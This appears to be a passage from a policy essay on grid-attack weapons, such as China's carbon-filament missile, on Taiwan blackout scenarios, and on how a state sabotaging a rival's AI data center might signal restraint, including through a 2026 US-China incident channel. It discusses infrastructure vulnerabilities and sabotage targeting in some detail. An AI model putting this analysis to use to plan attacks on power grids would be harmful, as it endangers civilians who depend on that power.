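On June 26, 2025, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed an animation of a missile attacking a substation with carbon filaments, according to *China Reveals Weapons to Destroy Power Grids* (2025). A ground vehicle launches the missile, which releases 90 small canisters over the target. The Kyiv Independent reports that the canisters bounce on the ground and then explode, after which the electrical equipment malfunctions. The missile has a stated range of 290 kilometers and a 490-kilogram warhead, and it affects an area of 10,000 square meters. Asia Times reports that CCTV attributed the concept to a state-owned aerospace company, and that nobody has disclosed whether the weapon is in service.

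Ten thousand square meters is a square with sides of 100 meters, so one missile might cover only part of a large switchyard. It could reach Taipei, less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese coast, but not any data center in the continental United States, so China would need hackers, saboteurs or a different missile to cut the power to an American AI campus.

Commentators soon connected the weapon with Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Earlier in 2025, *Naval and Merchant Ships*, a magazine with ties to China's defense industry, had described how to attack Taiwan's infrastructure and black out its cities, according to TVBS News' *China eyes city blackout warfare against Taiwan* (2025). Asia Times, apparently citing the same article, says that striking three key substations at once would have a 99.7 percent chance of blacking out all of northern Taiwan. An attack during a typhoon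 or an election would supposedly make other infrastructure collapse 40 percent faster.

The 99.7 percent figure is too precise to trust for an attack that has never happened, but the weakness behind it is real. A Taiwanese war game reported by the Financial Times found that greater Taipei depends on three transmission chokepoints linking it to power plants further south. But fibers work only on exposed conductors, so they would not affect indoor substation equipment. Taiwan could also learn from Serbia's repair crews, so China would probably have to keep firing or switch to explosives, as NATO did.

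Asia Times suggests that such a blackout could be "the opening act of a war designed to end without invasion at all." Franklin Kramer and colleagues at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describe a more violent scenario in which China then uses the chaos to attack Taiwan's political and military leaders. These are outsiders' guesses about Chinese intentions. Chinese military writers do discuss the need for care in cities, and RAND's Sale Lilly says they use an old idiom about killing rats in a porcelain shop.

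A state that leaves equipment intact may still have large aims. China, for example, would have good reason to keep Taiwan's transformers in working order, because it wants to govern the island afterward. A reversible attack would then serve a war of conquest, and knowing that their switchyards could be cleaned would not help the Taiwanese.

A blackout that came with a blockade would also be impossible to separate from economic war. Taiwan imports 97 percent of its energy and 70 percent of its food, and its exports in 2022 were worth 69 percent of its gross domestic product. According to a CSIS report cited by Asia Times, halving the island's trade could cause widespread blackouts and cripple its chip industry. Since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, a long blackout there could slow American AI more than a blackout at any one American data center campus.

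The discussion of Taiwan may also affect how Chinese officials would interpret a power cut at home. Although a magazine article is not government policy, officers who have read that a blackout can break a society's will to resist before a war starts are unlikely to assume that an American blackout in Inner Mongolia is aimed only at a training run.

### Ways to show that a cut is limited

An attacker could announce how long the outage will last. This would signal that the attacker had planned for it to end, and might stop panic from spreading. But with filaments or damaged lines, the attacker can only forecast when power will return. If a transformer catches fire, as at Nasiriyah, a promise that the outage would last a few hours will look like a lie. Announcing the length beforehand has another drawback, since the company will save a checkpoint, start its generators and wait.

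The announcement also reveals who the attacker is. A government that might have quietly tolerated an unexplained outage would then have to respond in public to an enemy that had claimed responsibility. A private message avoids this, but gives other governments no reason to believe that the attacker held back.

Sparing civilian supply would probably persuade more people than any statement, because neighbors who still have electricity can confirm it. The attacker would have to choose a campus with its own line and hope the disturbance stayed there, which the 2024 and 2026 incidents in Virginia suggest is far from certain. Whether civilians can be spared also depends on where the victim has built its data centers. Delaney proposes that those who favor MAIM should want data centers in remote places, away from critical civilian and military infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people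 and carry less risk of escalation. But those lower risks also make a remote campus a more tempting target, so a government that wants to avoid sabotage might prefer to leave its data centers near cities.

An attacker could also offer to restore what it had turned off. After a cyberattack, restoring the power remotely would only confirm that the intruder still had access. Revealing how the hackers got in would be more convincing, because the victim could then shut them out, but few intelligence agencies would give up their ability to repeat the threat.

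After physical damage, the offer would have to include equipment. The attacker is unlikely to have transformers ready that would fit the victim's substations. Even if it did, the victim might not accept equipment from the country that had just attacked its grid.

Mazarr's proposal avoids some of these problems by starting before any attack. He wants the United States and China to commit formally not to preempt each other's AI progress, and to support that commitment by being open about their plans. He concedes that they trust each other too little for promises alone to work. A promise to stop after one attack would be even harder to believe than a peacetime promise not to attack.

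On September 25, 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for "SI incidents," using Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence." China's State Council confirmed the channel the next day but wrote "AI incidents," as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a wider dialogue on AI would meet by November.

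In remarks released on November 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would use the channel to promptly notify each other of serious incidents involving their own models, but he gave no starting date or procedure, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Six days later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or how either side should respond to an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

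An attacker could try to use this channel to say that it had cut the power to one campus and would do nothing more, but Bessent described the channel as a way for a government to admit that one of its own models had caused trouble. The victim would also trust the sender even less after the attack, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) had listed mistrust among the obstacles to the channel before the leaders even agreed to create one. Once either side had used the channel to announce an attack, the other might suspect a trick the next time it received a warning about a real accident.

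The channel might be more useful for accidental blackouts. If a mechanical failure like the one in Virginia in July 2026 happened during a standoff over AI, Washington could ask Beijing whether it was responsible. Beijing would deny it either way, but it could offer technical details or take steps to show that its forces were not preparing an attack. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.
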